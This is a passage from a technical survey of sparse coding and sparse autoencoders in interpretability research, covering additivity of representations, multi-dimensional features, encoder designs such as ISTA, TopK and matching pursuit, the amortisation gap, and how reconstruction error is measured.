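The residual stream is a sum of the layers' outputs, but each layer computes its output with non-linear functions of everything before it. So whether the activation for an elephant and a ball together equals the sum of the activations for each alone depends on what the network has learned.

Klindt and colleagues tested whether images and activations add up in this way. They generated a picture of an elephant, a picture of a pink ball and a picture of both, and fed them to ViT-B/16, an image transformer. Then they added the vectors for the two single pictures and measured the sum's cosine similarity to the vector for the combined picture. They did the same with photographs of a dog, a cat and the two animals together. As a baseline, they used the similarity between the vectors of the two single pictures. Over ten examples, the sum's similarity to the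 combined picture was significantly higher than the baseline in the network's representation (p below 10⁻⁵), but not when they added the pixels (p about 0.88).

This is suggestive, but ten examples are very few, and the baseline is easy to beat. Suppose the vectors for the single pictures are perpendicular and of equal length, so the baseline is 0. If the vector for the combined picture were their sum plus an unrelated vector, perpendicular to that sum and equally long, the cosine similarity would still be 0.71. This would pass the test even though half of the squared length had nothing to do with either object. Cosine similarity also ignores length, so it can't distinguish a sum from an average. Occlusion is only one reason for the failure in pixels. The elephant may not be in the same place in both pictures, and adding pixels requires an exact match of position, whereas a network trained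 to recognise objects can be much less sensitive to where they are.

Klindt and colleagues also point out the binding problem, a limit that a larger sample would not remove. If a network represented a scene by adding vectors for "blue", "triangle", "red" and "square", a blue triangle with a red square would have the same representation as a red triangle with a blue square. A network that can tell these scenes apart must represent something more, such as a separate feature for "blue triangle". The dictionary can still be additive in that case, but its elements are combinations rather than the simple properties a person might list.

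### Why a non-linear network might combine things linearly

It is surprising that additivity holds even roughly, because both the network and the process that turns a scene into an image are non-linear. Klindt and colleagues explain it with identifiability theory, the study of when a learned representation must match the hidden variables behind the data. They rely on a theorem by Reizinger and colleagues (2024) about networks that classify.

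A simple version of the argument goes as follows. Let the vector u list the hidden properties of a scene, and let an unknown non-linear process turn u into an image. Each class c has a centre v_c, and scenes of that class scatter around it with probability proportional to exp(κ v_c·u), where κ sets how tightly they cluster. If all classes are equally common, Bayes's rule gives, for any two classes a and b,

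log P(a given u) − log P(b given u) = κ(v_a − v_b)·u

The network turns the image into a vector h(u). Its last step gives each class a score w_c·h(u) and converts the scores to probabilities in the usual way, so that for the network

log P(a) − log P(b) = (w_a − w_b)·h(u)

The cross-entropy loss is lowest when the network's probabilities equal the true ones, and then the two right-hand sides are equal for every pair of classes. If there are enough classes for the differences w_a − w_b to span the whole space, the only solution for h(u) is a fixed matrix times u. The network's non-linear layers have then inverted the non-linear process that made the image, up to a linear map. Linear maps preserve addition, so properties that add in u also add in the representation.

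The theorem's assumptions are strong. Training has to reach the global minimum of the loss. The image has to determine u completely, which it can't when one object hides another. The theorem places u on the surface of a sphere, with most of its entries non-zero, while sparse coding assumes mostly zeros. The theorem also requires the representation to have as many dimensions as u, which, as Klindt and colleagues acknowledge, rules out superposition. The proof concerns the vector that the classifier reads at the end of the network, whereas researchers often apply dictionary learning to the middle layers. So the theorem shows that training can make a non-linear network additive, but it doesn't cover the networks and layers where sparse autoencoders are most used.

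### Features that fill more than one dimension

For networks, the usual form of the additive model is the linear representation hypothesis. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, point out that the hypothesis has historically combined two claims. One is that every feature lies along a single line. The other is that an activation is a sparse sum of features. They dispute only the claim about lines, and propose that

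x = V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + …

where each fᵢ is now a short vector instead of a single number, and the matrix Vᵢ places it in the activation space.

Any group of ordinary features could be mistaken for one multi-dimensional feature, so Engels and colleagues need a way to exclude such groups. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into two parts that are statistically independent, or into two parts that never occur together. A place's latitude and longitude might be independent parts, and different dog breeds might be parts that never occur together. A circle is irreducible because its two coordinates satisfy a² + b² = 1, so knowing one nearly determines the other, and both are non-zero almost everywhere.

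"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" looks for irreducible features by grouping the dictionary elements of sparse autoencoders by direction and examining the part of each activation that one group reconstructs. In GPT-2, this method found the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century, each arranged in order around a circle. Among 1,000 groups, those for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on a combined score for irreducibility. Mistral 7B, a larger model, also has circles for days and months.

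Engels and colleagues then gave the models problems such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B solved 31 of 49 problems with days and 125 of 144 with months. When they moved the activation to another day's place on the circle and replaced everything else with its average, the answer changed almost as much as if they had replaced the whole activation, at least in early layers. So for this task the circle holds nearly all the relevant information about the day.

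If activations represent the seven days of the week as evenly spaced directions on a circle, neighboring days are 51.4 degrees apart. If each day's vector has length 1, the vectors for Monday and Wednesday add up to a vector of length 1.25 in Tuesday's direction. In a dictionary with one element per day, coefficients of 1 for Monday and Wednesday would therefore describe the same activation as a coefficient of 1.25 for Tuesday. The usual reading, in which each non-zero coefficient marks something present in the input, doesn't work for these elements.

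It is less clear whether the points between the days mean anything. Engels and colleagues found that in Mistral 7B, "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday, and took this as a sign that the circle represents continuous time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced the shifts in Llama-3.1-8B but interpreted them differently. Clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while the gaps between days were 44 to 60 degrees. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far as clock times did. Nearly all the variation with clock time lay outside the plane of the circle. Pushing an activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large push along a direction for "late" outside the plane changed it by 1.1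 hours.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that the days behave like seven separate states arranged on a circle. If so, an ordinary dictionary with one latent per day is a reasonable description, since two of those latents are rarely needed for the same activation. But there are only seven days to begin with, and the experiment didn't test quantities with many more values. Another of their results supports additivity. In excerpts from web pages, activations for the same day scattered by 0.65 of the circle's radius. When they swapped the other six days into each excerpt and subtracted the average of all seven activations, the scatter fell to 0.23. The surrounding text therefore mostly shifts all seven days by the same vector, as expected if an activation is the sum of a context part and a day part.

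Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break a line in fixed-width text, which requires tracking how many characters the line already contains. They averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages form a twisting curve, with 95% of their variance in only six dimensions. A sparse dictionary covers this curve with ten latents, two or three of them active at a time. Changing the activation within those six dimensions was enough to change whether the model started a new line.

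A linear regression also explains 98.5% of the variance in the count. A good linear probe therefore doesn't show that a feature lies along a single line.

Gurnee and colleagues give two reasons for the curve. First, if 150 counts lay on a straight line, far enough apart to distinguish neighbours, the largest would need a very long vector, and transformers handle such vectors badly. A curve can keep neighbouring counts apart while the vectors stay similar in length. Second, a curve lets the model compare the count with the width of the line of text, which it must do to detect when the line is nearly full. Attention heads (the parts of a transformer that pass information between tokens) make this comparison by multiplying vectors. If the count and width were single numbers, multiplying a count of 55 by a width of 60 would give 3,300, while a width of 100 would give 5,500, a larger product even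 though the end of the line is further away. With curves, an attention head can rotate one against the other so that the product peaks when the count is slightly below the width.

Near the end of the model, the number of characters left in the line of text and the length of the next word lie on two curves in nearly perpendicular subspaces. When Gurnee and colleagues added the vectors for the two quantities, a flat plane separated the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. So these curved features still combine by addition, as Engels and colleagues proposed, and only the assumption that each feature lies along a single straight line fails.

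*From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) cites a truly non-linear example from Csordás and colleagues (2024), who studied small recurrent networks that learned to repeat a sequence. These networks mark a token's position by the size of its vector instead of its direction, in layers like those of an onion. "A in first place" and "A in second place" share one direction at different scales, so a larger value along that direction means a different position, not more of the same thing. No linear readout can separate the layers. Onion-like codes contradict the usual reading of a coefficient much more seriously than circles do, but this example comes from a simple copying task in a small network.

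### Are neighbouring tokens and patches independent?

Parts can add up exactly without varying independently. In the uniformly lit patch, a change in the light scales all the coefficients together. Natural images have other dependencies, since elements along the same contour tend to be active at the same time. Standard sparse coding still penalises each coefficient separately.

The usual objective also treats data points as independent. It sums a penalty over tokens or patches, which in the probabilistic interpretation means multiplying their priors. In a French text, a latent for "French" that stays active for ten tokens therefore adds the same penalty as ten unrelated latents of the same strength, each active on a different one of those tokens.

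Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, argue that this prior fits language models badly. In activations from two models, they found that the effective number of dimensions grows steadily with a token's position in the text, whereas the usual prior implies the same number of active latents at every position. They also found that the activations of the preceding 500 tokens can account for up to 80% of the variance of the current one. Chance explains only part of this, since 500 random directions in a 2,000-dimensional space would capture about a quarter of the variance of an unrelated vector.

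They argue that as the number of dimensions grows, an autoencoder may give two nearly identical activations different descriptions. Suppose activations vary in m directions around some point, and the autoencoder allows at most K active latents. If K is no larger than m, it can reconstruct those activations accurately only by switching between different sets of latents.

Coefficients can still be correlated when the prior treats them as independent. If the data strongly supports "French" on ten tokens in a row, a sparse autoencoder can find it on all ten. The prior matters when several explanations fit about equally well, because it doesn't favour the one that agrees with the neighbouring tokens.

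Lubana and colleagues propose Temporal Feature Analysis, which splits each activation into a part that an attention mechanism can predict from earlier tokens and a remainder that is new. It assumes independence over time only for the new part. The predictable part followed slow changes, such as the events of a story, and correctly parsed garden path sentences, whose beginnings suggest a wrong reading. Standard sparse autoencoders did poorly on these tasks.

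Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) make the corresponding argument for image networks in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*. They prove that shuffling an image's patches, together with their coefficients, leaves the usual objective unchanged. The activations, however, do depend on the layout. In DINOv2, an image transformer, a patch's true neighbours predict its activation better than the same number of random patches from the same image.

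Their method, Spatial-SAE, splits the coefficients of patch i into a smooth part sᵢ and a local part rᵢ, and adds a term proportional to

Σ wᵢⱼ(‖sᵢ − sⱼ‖² − ‖rᵢ − rⱼ‖²)

where the sum runs over pairs of neighbouring patches and wᵢⱼ is the weight of each pair. The term penalises differences between neighbours in the smooth part and rewards them in the local part. (A further penalty keeps the local part from growing without limit.)

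Mencattini and colleagues first tested this on synthetic data with a known dictionary, using four variants of the sparse autoencoder that differ in how they set coefficients to zero. Averaged over the variants, Spatial-SAE recovered the true concepts better in 288 of 300 settings. It reconstructed the data worse every time with three of the variants, but better every time with the fourth, JumpReLU, which sets every coefficient below a learned threshold to zero. Better recovery therefore doesn't have to come with worse reconstruction. They deliberately didn't generate the data from their own prior, but they built it from smooth and local parts, which suits their method. Compared with the same two-part autoencoder without the spatial term, the largest gain was 6.9 percentage points in F1 for detecting which concepts are present.

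The true concepts in real DINOv2 activations are unknown, so the evaluation compared latents with labelled regions of photographs. For one variant, the score of the best latent for each class, relative to a supervised probe, rose from 57.5 to 65.4. Reconstruction got worse, mostly in fine spatial detail, with explained variance falling by 0.11 for the coarsest patterns and 0.37 for the finest. A measure of how well the coefficients follow region boundaries also rose, from 15.5 to 25.9, but training directly encourages neighbouring patches to agree, so the comparison with labelled classes is stronger evidence.

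## How are the coefficients computed?

Even with a fixed dictionary, sparse coding has to run a new search for each data point's coefficients, whereas a sparse autoencoder computes them with its trained encoder. Statisticians call the second approach amortised inference because it spreads the computation used in training over all later uses.

### Searching for the coefficients

A standard search alternates between reducing the reconstruction error and shrinking the coefficients. With the penalty λ Σ |zᵢ| and coefficients that can't be negative, one step is

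z ← ReLU(z + s·Dᵀ(x − Dz) − sλ/2)

The residual x − Dz is the part of the input that the current coefficients leave unexplained. Multiplying it by Dᵀ gives each element a score for how well it matches the residual. Each coefficient moves in proportion to its score, and s sets the step size. The search then subtracts a fixed amount from every coefficient and applies the ReLU. If coefficients can have either sign, it instead moves each one towards zero by up to that amount. This method is the iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm, or ISTA.

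In a small example, the elements are d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (1, 1)/√2, the input is (1, 1), λ = 1 and s = 0.5. All coefficients start at zero, so the first residual is the input, and the scores are 1, 1 and 1.41. After one step the coefficients are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.46. Together they account for more than half of the input, so the next scores drop to 0.43, 0.43 and 0.60. The scores for d₁ and d₂ are now too small to offset the subtraction, so their coefficients fall by about 0.04 per step, while the coefficient of d₃ rises by about 0.05. On the eighth step the coefficients of d₁ and d₂ reach zero, and that of d₃ then rises to 0.91 and stays there.

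d₁ and d₃ compete because they share a residual, although the formula contains no direct comparison between them. Whatever d₃ explains is removed from the residual, so d₁ can no longer match it. This is known as explaining away.

In 2008 Christopher Rozell and colleagues published the locally competitive algorithm, which performs the same minimisation in a way that a group of neurons could. Each element has a unit with an internal state uᵢ. The unit's output zᵢ is the amount by which uᵢ exceeds the threshold λ/2, or zero if it doesn't exceed it. For elements of length 1, the state changes at a rate proportional to

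dᵢ·x − uᵢ − Σⱼ≠ᵢ (dᵢ·dⱼ)zⱼ

The first term is the input's match with the unit's element, and the second makes the state decay. The third is inhibition from the other active units, which is stronger the more their elements overlap with this unit's element. For the input (1, 1), d₃ has the best match and crosses the threshold first. The other two may fire briefly, but d₃ soon suppresses them. Once the network settles, d₃ has an output of 0.91 and inhibits d₁ by 0.71 × 0.91 = 0.65, which leaves the state of d₁ at 0.35, below the threshold of 0.5.

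This version matters for the theory of V1 because inhibition between cells with overlapping receptive fields removes the need for a separate stage that calculates a residual.

### Predicting them in one pass

If ISTA starts from zero, its first step is ReLU(s·Dᵀx − sλ/2), which has the same form as the encoder of a sparse autoencoder with tied weights. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) similarly compares a ReLU encoder to a learned ISTA without the iterations. In the example, all three elements were active after the first step, and it took seven more steps to remove two of them.

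Learned encoders began in vision research, as a way to avoid running the search on every image. Gregor and LeCun (2010), in *Emergence of Complex-Like Cells in a Temporal Product Network*, built on a method of 2008 called predictive sparse decomposition. It adds a term to the sparse coding objective:

‖x − Dz‖² + ‖z − Enc(x)‖² + α Σ |zᵢ|

For each image patch, the encoder Enc computes an initial estimate of z. A search then improves the estimate, and training adjusts both the dictionary and the encoder to fit the improved z. After training, the encoder can compute the coefficients without the search. The original encoder applied an S-shaped function, tanh, to a linear map of the patch. Because tanh is steepest at zero, it passed on even tiny responses, which made sparse output very difficult to produce. Gregor and LeCun made the function flat around zero, which roughly halved the prediction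 error. The threshold in today's encoders serves the same purpose.

A sparse autoencoder does not search for coefficients, even during training. Predictive sparse decomposition fits its dictionary to coefficients that a search has corrected, whereas a sparse autoencoder fits its dictionary to its encoder's output. A poor encoder can therefore lead to a poor dictionary as well as poor coefficients.

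An encoder with its own weights can avoid some, but not all, of the errors of tied weights. Suppose the unit for d₃ fires when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ exceeds a threshold t, and it should fire on (1, 1) but not on (1, 0) or (0, 1). Then w₁ + w₂ must be greater than t, while neither weight alone is. Both conditions can hold only if the weights and the threshold are positive. But then the unit also fires on the input (c, 0) once c is greater than t/w₁. With weights of 0.71 and a threshold of 1, for example, (2, 0) gets a score of 1.41, the same as (1, 1). The iterative search avoids this error because it gives (2, 0) a coefficient of 1.5 on d₁ and zero on d₃, and the coefficient on d₃ stays at zero however large c becomes.

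A single layer of ReLU units cannot compute all the best coefficients, whatever its weights. This is easiest to see when the penalty is very small. For inputs with no negative entries, the best coefficient on d₁ is then the amount by which x₁ exceeds x₂, and the best coefficient on d₃ is √2 times the smaller of the two entries. One ReLU unit can compute the first as ReLU(x₁ − x₂). The smaller entry is x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), so an encoder can compute the coefficient on d₃ by passing the first unit's output to a unit in a second layer. Gregor and LeCun took this further in another 2010 paper, which turned a fixed number of ISTA steps into the layers of a network and learned its weights from data.

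### ReLU, TopK and JumpReLU

Most sparse autoencoders keep the single layer and differ in how they turn its scores into coefficients. Suppose three latents have scores of 0.3, 1.2 and 2.0. A ReLU with a bias of −1 gives 0, 0.2 and 1.0. The bias removes the weak score but also reduces the strong ones, and the L1 penalty used in training shrinks coefficients further. A JumpReLU removes scores below a threshold and leaves the rest unchanged, so a threshold of 1 gives 0, 1.2 and 2.0. TopK keeps the k largest scores, so k = 1 gives 0, 0 and 2.0. It needs no sparsity penalty because k sets the L0 directly.

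TopK also adds some competition, because whether a latent fires depends on the scores of the others. With tied weights and k = 1, it picks the right element for both (1, 1) and (2, 0). But the input (2, 1) needs two elements, with coefficients of 1 on d₁ and 1.41 on d₃ (again with a very small penalty). Setting k = 2 selects the right pair but gives them coefficients of 2 and 2.12, because each score is computed without subtracting what the other element explains. It also makes d₃ fire on (2, 0) again. BatchTopK keeps the largest scores across a batch of activations instead of a fixed number per input, so some inputs can use more latents than others.

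*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) compared these variants on artificial activations with 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions. JumpReLU and BatchTopK detected the features almost equally well when 20 or 25 latents were active on average.

The variants above all produce coefficients of zero or more, while classical sparse coding allows negative ones. For an image element, a negative coefficient means the same pattern with light and dark swapped. An autoencoder with non-negative coefficients needs two latents to represent both directions along a line.

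In *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026) built a latent that can be positive or negative and is zero when its input is close to zero. They tested it at three places in each of two language models, Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B. At three of the six places, an autoencoder with 16,384 signed latents explained at least as much variance as one with 32,768 non-negative latents. At the other three, its explained variance was no more than 0.025 lower.

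A signed coefficient saves space by letting one latent stand for a different feature on each side of zero. Wieciech and colleagues had the two sides of each latent judged blind and found that nameable opposites, such as "too high" and "too low", were rare. This fits the toy models of superposition, where training often stored two unrelated features in opposite directions, a pairing that makes the latent harder to describe.

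### The amortisation gap

The amortisation gap is the difference between an encoder's coefficients and the best ones available with the same dictionary. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) proved in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* that a one-layer encoder, a linear map followed by a ReLU, always has this gap under fairly general conditions. They assume N sources, of which up to K can be non-zero at a time, with K at least 2. A linear map compresses the sources into M dimensions, where K log(N/K) ≤ M < N. This map must also roughly preserve the lengths of sparse vectors, so that a search could recover the sources, up to their signs. Under these conditions, the one-layer encoder still can't recover every permitted combination of sources.

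The proof starts with inputs that have one active source each. Unit 1 must output the exact size of source 1 when only source 1 is active, and it must receive zero or less when only source 2 is active, so that the ReLU outputs zero. When both are active, unit 1 receives the sum of these two scores, because the map is linear. This sum must still equal the size of source 1, so the score from source 2 must be exactly zero. The same argument applies to every pair, so each unit must respond only to its own source. That requires N independent readouts, but an activation with M dimensions can provide only M.

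A ReLU can remove negative interference from a silent unit, but not from an active one. The proof leaves out biases, though O'Neill and colleagues state that the result extends to encoders with them.

The theorem concerns exact recovery in every case and does not quantify the gap. O'Neill and colleagues contrast it with earlier proofs that a one-layer autoencoder can succeed on most randomly drawn inputs if its weights start close to the true dictionary.

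Vompa obtained a guarantee of this weaker kind for linear readouts. Take m features with random directions in d dimensions, k of them active with coefficients no larger than 1, and no noise. For any particular choice of active features, the readout is off by less than ε on every feature, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ)

The required width grows in proportion to k here, whereas it must grow almost as fast as k squared when a linear readout has to work for every combination. But the constants limit how many active features the formula covers. For GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model with 768 dimensions, it covers only about six, given 16,896 features, a tolerance of 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure. The bound is conservative, so a readout may work with many more, but the bound doesn't show that interference is negligible when dozens of features are active.

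To measure the amortisation gap, O'Neill and colleagues generated data from 16 sources in 8 dimensions, with three active at a time. They scored each method by matching its coefficients to the true sources and averaging the correlations. When they supplied the true dictionary, the best method started with the autoencoder's coefficients and improved them by a search. This is the clearest evidence of the gap, because the methods all used the same dictionary. A deeper encoder, with a hidden layer between input and coefficients, also scored nearly 10% higher than the standard one.

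When the methods also had to learn the dictionary, sparse coding recovered the sources more than 10% better than the other methods. Both sparse coding and the deeper encoder recovered the dictionary about 10% better than the sparse autoencoder, which suggests that a weak encoder harms the dictionary it is trained with. Sparse coding stayed ahead across nearly all the sizes tested. Its lead was largest where compressed sensing predicts that recovery is possible, and smaller when some sources were much more common than others. A larger test used 1,000 sources, 200 dimensions and 20 active sources, with encoders trained directly on the true coefficients. The deeper encoder's advantage over the standard one was slightly greater in this test than in the small version.

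The test on a real network used the residual stream at layer 9 of GPT-2 Small. Each method learned 16,896 elements from 406 million tokens of web text. The deeper encoder had one hidden layer of 8,448 units, and the version of the locally competitive algorithm ran 100 steps per batch. The language model GPT-4o then wrote descriptions of 500 randomly chosen elements per method, and the interpretability score measured how well the descriptions predicted when each element was active.

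| Method | Normalised error | Average L0 | Median interpretability F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.061 | 35.7 | about 0.6 |
| Deeper encoder | 0.055 | 31.1 | 0.83 |
| Locally competitive algorithm | 0.070 | about 18.6 | about 0.6 |

The deeper encoder had a lower error with fewer active latents, and its latents were much easier to describe. However, 22% of them never fired, compared with 11% for the standard autoencoder. This is good evidence that an encoder doesn't have to be simple for its latents to be interpretable.

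The result for the locally competitive algorithm is harder to judge. It had the highest error but used about half as many elements as the autoencoder. None of its coefficients were exactly zero, and the L0 in the table counts only those above 0.00001. The thresholds in Rozell's algorithm produce exact zeros, so this version probably worked more like ordinary gradient descent. O'Neill and colleagues write that they had not optimised it for experiments of this size, and they attribute its weaker results mainly to poor training. The comparison therefore shows little about what a well-tuned search would find in GPT-2. O'Neill and colleagues also couldn't explain why the deeper encoder's latents scored so much better than the autoencoder's.

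### Can a method be too strong?

A better solution to the sparse coding problem may not be a better description of the network. Bricken and colleagues (2023) worried that iterative methods might be "too strong", meaning that they could recover features from the activations that the model itself can't access. Exact compressed sensing is NP-hard (no known algorithm solves every case in a practical amount of time), so they reasoned that the network can't be doing it. A sparse autoencoder has nearly the same structure as one of the model's own feed-forward layers, a linear map followed by a simple non-linearity, so it should be about as good as such a layer at recovering features.

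In the toy example, a search can assign d₃ to (1, 1) but not to (2, 0). If every unit in the next layer that reads d₃ responds equally to both vectors, the search has separated two vectors that this layer doesn't distinguish.

O'Neill and colleagues reply that the comparison with one layer is too restrictive. Many rounds of attention and feed-forward computation produce a transformer's activations, so a single linear map and threshold may be too simple to decode them. Vompa cites a 2025 result by Liu and colleagues that transformers can provably implement learned iterative decoding of the ISTA type, so later layers could use features that no single layer can read accurately. Vompa also suggests that the limits of one-pass encoders may explain why sparse autoencoders fail on new combinations of features. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026), by Barin-Pacela and colleagues, examines this failure.

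NP-hardness is the weakest part of the original argument. It applies to finding the sparsest solution in the worst case, while ISTA solves an easier problem using only matrix multiplications and thresholds, which transformers also have. The rest of the argument still has some merit. Liu's result shows what a transformer can be built to do, but Vompa acknowledges that nobody knows how far language models do it. High interpretability scores don't resolve this either, because a person could recognise a pattern that the model never uses.

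One compromise is to learn the dictionary with a sparse autoencoder and use a search only for the coefficients. This limits the search to directions that a one-pass encoder was able to learn, but the search may still assign those directions to inputs where the network doesn't detect them.

In the theory of V1, the search for coefficients is part of the hypothesis about what the cortex does, so this problem doesn't arise in the same form. In a language model, the search is only the researcher's tool, so we learn little from its success about how the network extracts information from its own activations.

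### Matching pursuit

Researchers have since built autoencoders that keep part of the search. Several use matching pursuit, a greedy method that Mallat and Zhang introduced in 1993. It scores every element against the residual, picks the one with the highest score, subtracts that element's contribution from the residual and repeats.

For the input (2, 1), the three elements above have scores of 2, 1 and 2.12. Matching pursuit first selects d₃ with a coefficient of 2.12, leaving a residual of (0.5, −0.5), and then selects d₁ with a coefficient of 0.5. These are the right two elements, but the coefficients that reproduce the input exactly are 1 on d₁ and 1.41 on d₃. The first coefficient was too large, and matching pursuit adjusts it only if it selects d₃ again. Orthogonal matching pursuit, a variant that requires more computation, avoids this by refitting the coefficients of all selected elements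 after every step.

*From Flat to Hierarchical* introduced an autoencoder, MP-SAE, whose encoder is a fixed number of these steps. On activations from four image models, it explained more variance than standard sparse autoencoders with the same number of active latents. In a test with 20 artificial concepts arranged as parents and children, it was the only method that recovered the relations both within and between levels, as long as concepts on the same level didn't overlap too much. Researchers can also change its number of active latents after training, because an extra step never increases the error. By contrast, *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that a TopK autoencoder often gets worse when k is much larger than in training, because its decoder has adapted to the exact number of elements it summed in training.

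Vompa compared matching pursuit with TopK and with another iterative encoder, which updates all coefficients together and keeps the largest after each step. All used 32 active latents. On the image model CLIP, TopK explained 70.0% of the variance, eight joint updates 75.8% and matching pursuit 76.2%. On the language model Qwen3-4B, all three explained about 99.9%, but replacing the original activation with the reconstruction raised the model's loss by 0.100 for TopK, 0.041 for matching pursuit and 0.125 for eight joint updates. Vompa attributes matching pursuit's advantage to a few very large coefficients in Qwen's activations, which a greedy method can subtract first without disturbing the small ones. So more iterations don't guarantee a better result, and the best encoder may depend on the model.

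Better reconstruction can also come from the wrong features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso could check this because they used artificial activations whose true features they knew. Matching pursuit reconstructed these activations best but recovered the features poorly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then put the features into fewer dimensions, from 1,536 down to 256, so that their directions overlapped more. As the overlap grew, the other autoencoders explained less variance, while matching pursuit explained more even though its recovery of the true features got worse. With so many overlapping directions, it could fit the activations well using combinations that didn't match the features that had produced them.

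This seems to contradict the synthetic results of O'Neill and colleagues, where stronger inference improved recovery, but the test conditions differed. Their tests had no noise or correlations between sources, and the main one had only three active sources. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used correlated and hierarchical features, with about 34 active at a time. They also deliberately gave the autoencoders only 4,096 latents for 16,384 features. Since no method could represent all the features separately, an encoder with more freedom had more ways to fit the data with mixtures of features.

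Another of their results suggests that the one-pass form isn't always the main obstacle. They trained a separate logistic regression, which is also a linear score with a threshold, to detect each of the 4,096 most common features from labelled examples. These detectors reached an average F1 of 0.97, while the best sparse autoencoder reached about 0.88. In this data, a linear score was enough to detect most of these features almost perfectly, and much of the autoencoders' shortfall came from having to learn the features without labels and with too few latents.

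### The geometry behind each encoder

Each type of encoder also makes an assumption about how concepts are arranged in activation space. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana et al., 2025) derives these assumptions from the region in which a latent fires. For ReLU and JumpReLU, that region is one side of a flat boundary. The unit for d₃ failed because any flat boundary that separates (1, 1) from (1, 0) and (0, 1) also puts large multiples of (1, 0) or (0, 1) on the same side as (1, 1). The iterative search activates d₃ only when both entries are large enough, which gives a region with a corner. TopK latents fire in pyramid-shaped regions with their tips at the origin, which suits concepts that differ in direction. But because k is fixed, TopK also assumes that every concept requires the same number of latents.

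Hindupur and colleagues tested these predictions on artificial clusters of points, each representing one concept. In two dimensions, ReLU and JumpReLU identified a cluster perfectly when a straight line could separate it from the others. Otherwise, their F1 score never rose above about 0.5. In 128 dimensions, the clusters varied along 6, 14, 30, 62 or 126 directions. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only if k was larger than the number of directions along which that cluster varied. The other encoders used more latents for clusters that varied along more directions.

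An encoder called SpaDE compares an activation with a set of learned points and uses the distances to set the coefficients. It identified both kinds of two-dimensional cluster perfectly. On activations from the image model DINOv2, it had the most specialised latents for all ten classes of photograph.

Those tests favour an encoder based on distance, because every point belonged to exactly one concept. Most work on superposition assumes that many features are present at once and add up. SpaDE's coefficients always sum to 1, so activating one more latent means reducing the others, even if the features they stand for are independent. Hindupur and colleagues don't present SpaDE as the best encoder for every case, and note that overlapping concepts may behave differently.

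## What does the reconstruction error contain?

Sparse coding and sparse autoencoders both minimise the squared length of x − Dz, the part of a data point x that the dictionary D doesn't reproduce. In the image model, this remainder is the noise term ε, which covers camera noise and any detail the theory isn't meant to explain. Olshausen and Field's 10% error therefore doesn't count against a theory about the shape of receptive fields.

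Unlike sensory input, an activation contains no sensor noise. A network computes it by fixed arithmetic, so the same text gives the same activation every time, apart from rounding. The network therefore computed everything in the reconstruction error, though it doesn't necessarily use it later.

If V1 works as sparse coding theory proposes, later visual areas receive only the coefficients, so they don't get any information the coefficients omit. A language model's later layers receive the whole activation, including anything the autoencoder's reconstruction omits. The reconstruction error is therefore missing only from the researcher's account of the model.

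### Which errors count?

Squared error weights all pixels equally, but it gives more weight to patterns with higher variance. Suppose images consist of a coarse pattern with a variance of 99 and a fine pattern with a variance of 1. A dictionary that omits the fine pattern still explains 99% of the variance. After whitening rescales the patterns to equal variance, the same omission leaves half of the variance unexplained. A filter F changes the error from ‖x − Dz‖² to ‖F(x − Dz)‖². Olshausen and Field's filter whitened all but the finest detail, so their dictionary could reduce the error by representing edges, but could reduce it little by representing detail at the scale of single pixels, where noise is relatively strong.

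Researchers usually only rescale activations before training. Templeton and colleagues multiplied all activations by a single number. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, scaled each activation to length 1 before training TopK autoencoders with up to 16 million latents on GPT-4 activations. Neither step equalizes variance across directions, so the error still depends mostly on the directions in which activations vary most.

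### Measuring the error

The most common measure is variance explained:

1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

where x̂ is the reconstruction and x̄ is the mean activation. Always guessing the mean scores 0 and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. Templeton and colleagues' three dictionaries, which ranged from about 1 million to 34 million latents, each explained at least 65%, so up to 35% of the variance was missing.

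The relative size of the reconstruction error depends on what it is divided by. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) divide it by the activation's squared length instead of the variance. If the mean activation has a squared length of 9 and the variance around it is 1, an error of 0.3 is 30% of the variance but only about 3% of the squared length.

Variance explained says nothing about what the network does with the missing part. To find out, researchers put the reconstruction back. They run the network up to the chosen layer, replace x with x̂, let the later layers continue and measure the rise in the loss, the penalty for predicting the next token badly. Many papers report this as the share of loss recovered:

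(loss with x set to zero − loss with x̂) / (loss with x set to zero − normal loss)

By this measure, Gao and colleagues' largest autoencoder recovered 98.2%. But with the reconstruction in place, GPT-4's loss only matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. Both results can hold because the measure's baseline sets the residual stream to zero. This ruins the model's predictions, so almost any reconstruction looks good in comparison. If the normal loss were 2 and the zeroed loss 12, a score of 98.2% would correspond to a loss of 2.18, and a rise of 0.18 is large for a language model. Some researchers replace the activation with its mean instead of zero. If that gave a loss of 6, the same reconstruction would score 95.5%. Shi and colleagues point out that published scores use both baselines and that the two kinds of score need to be interpreted separately.

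### Shrinkage

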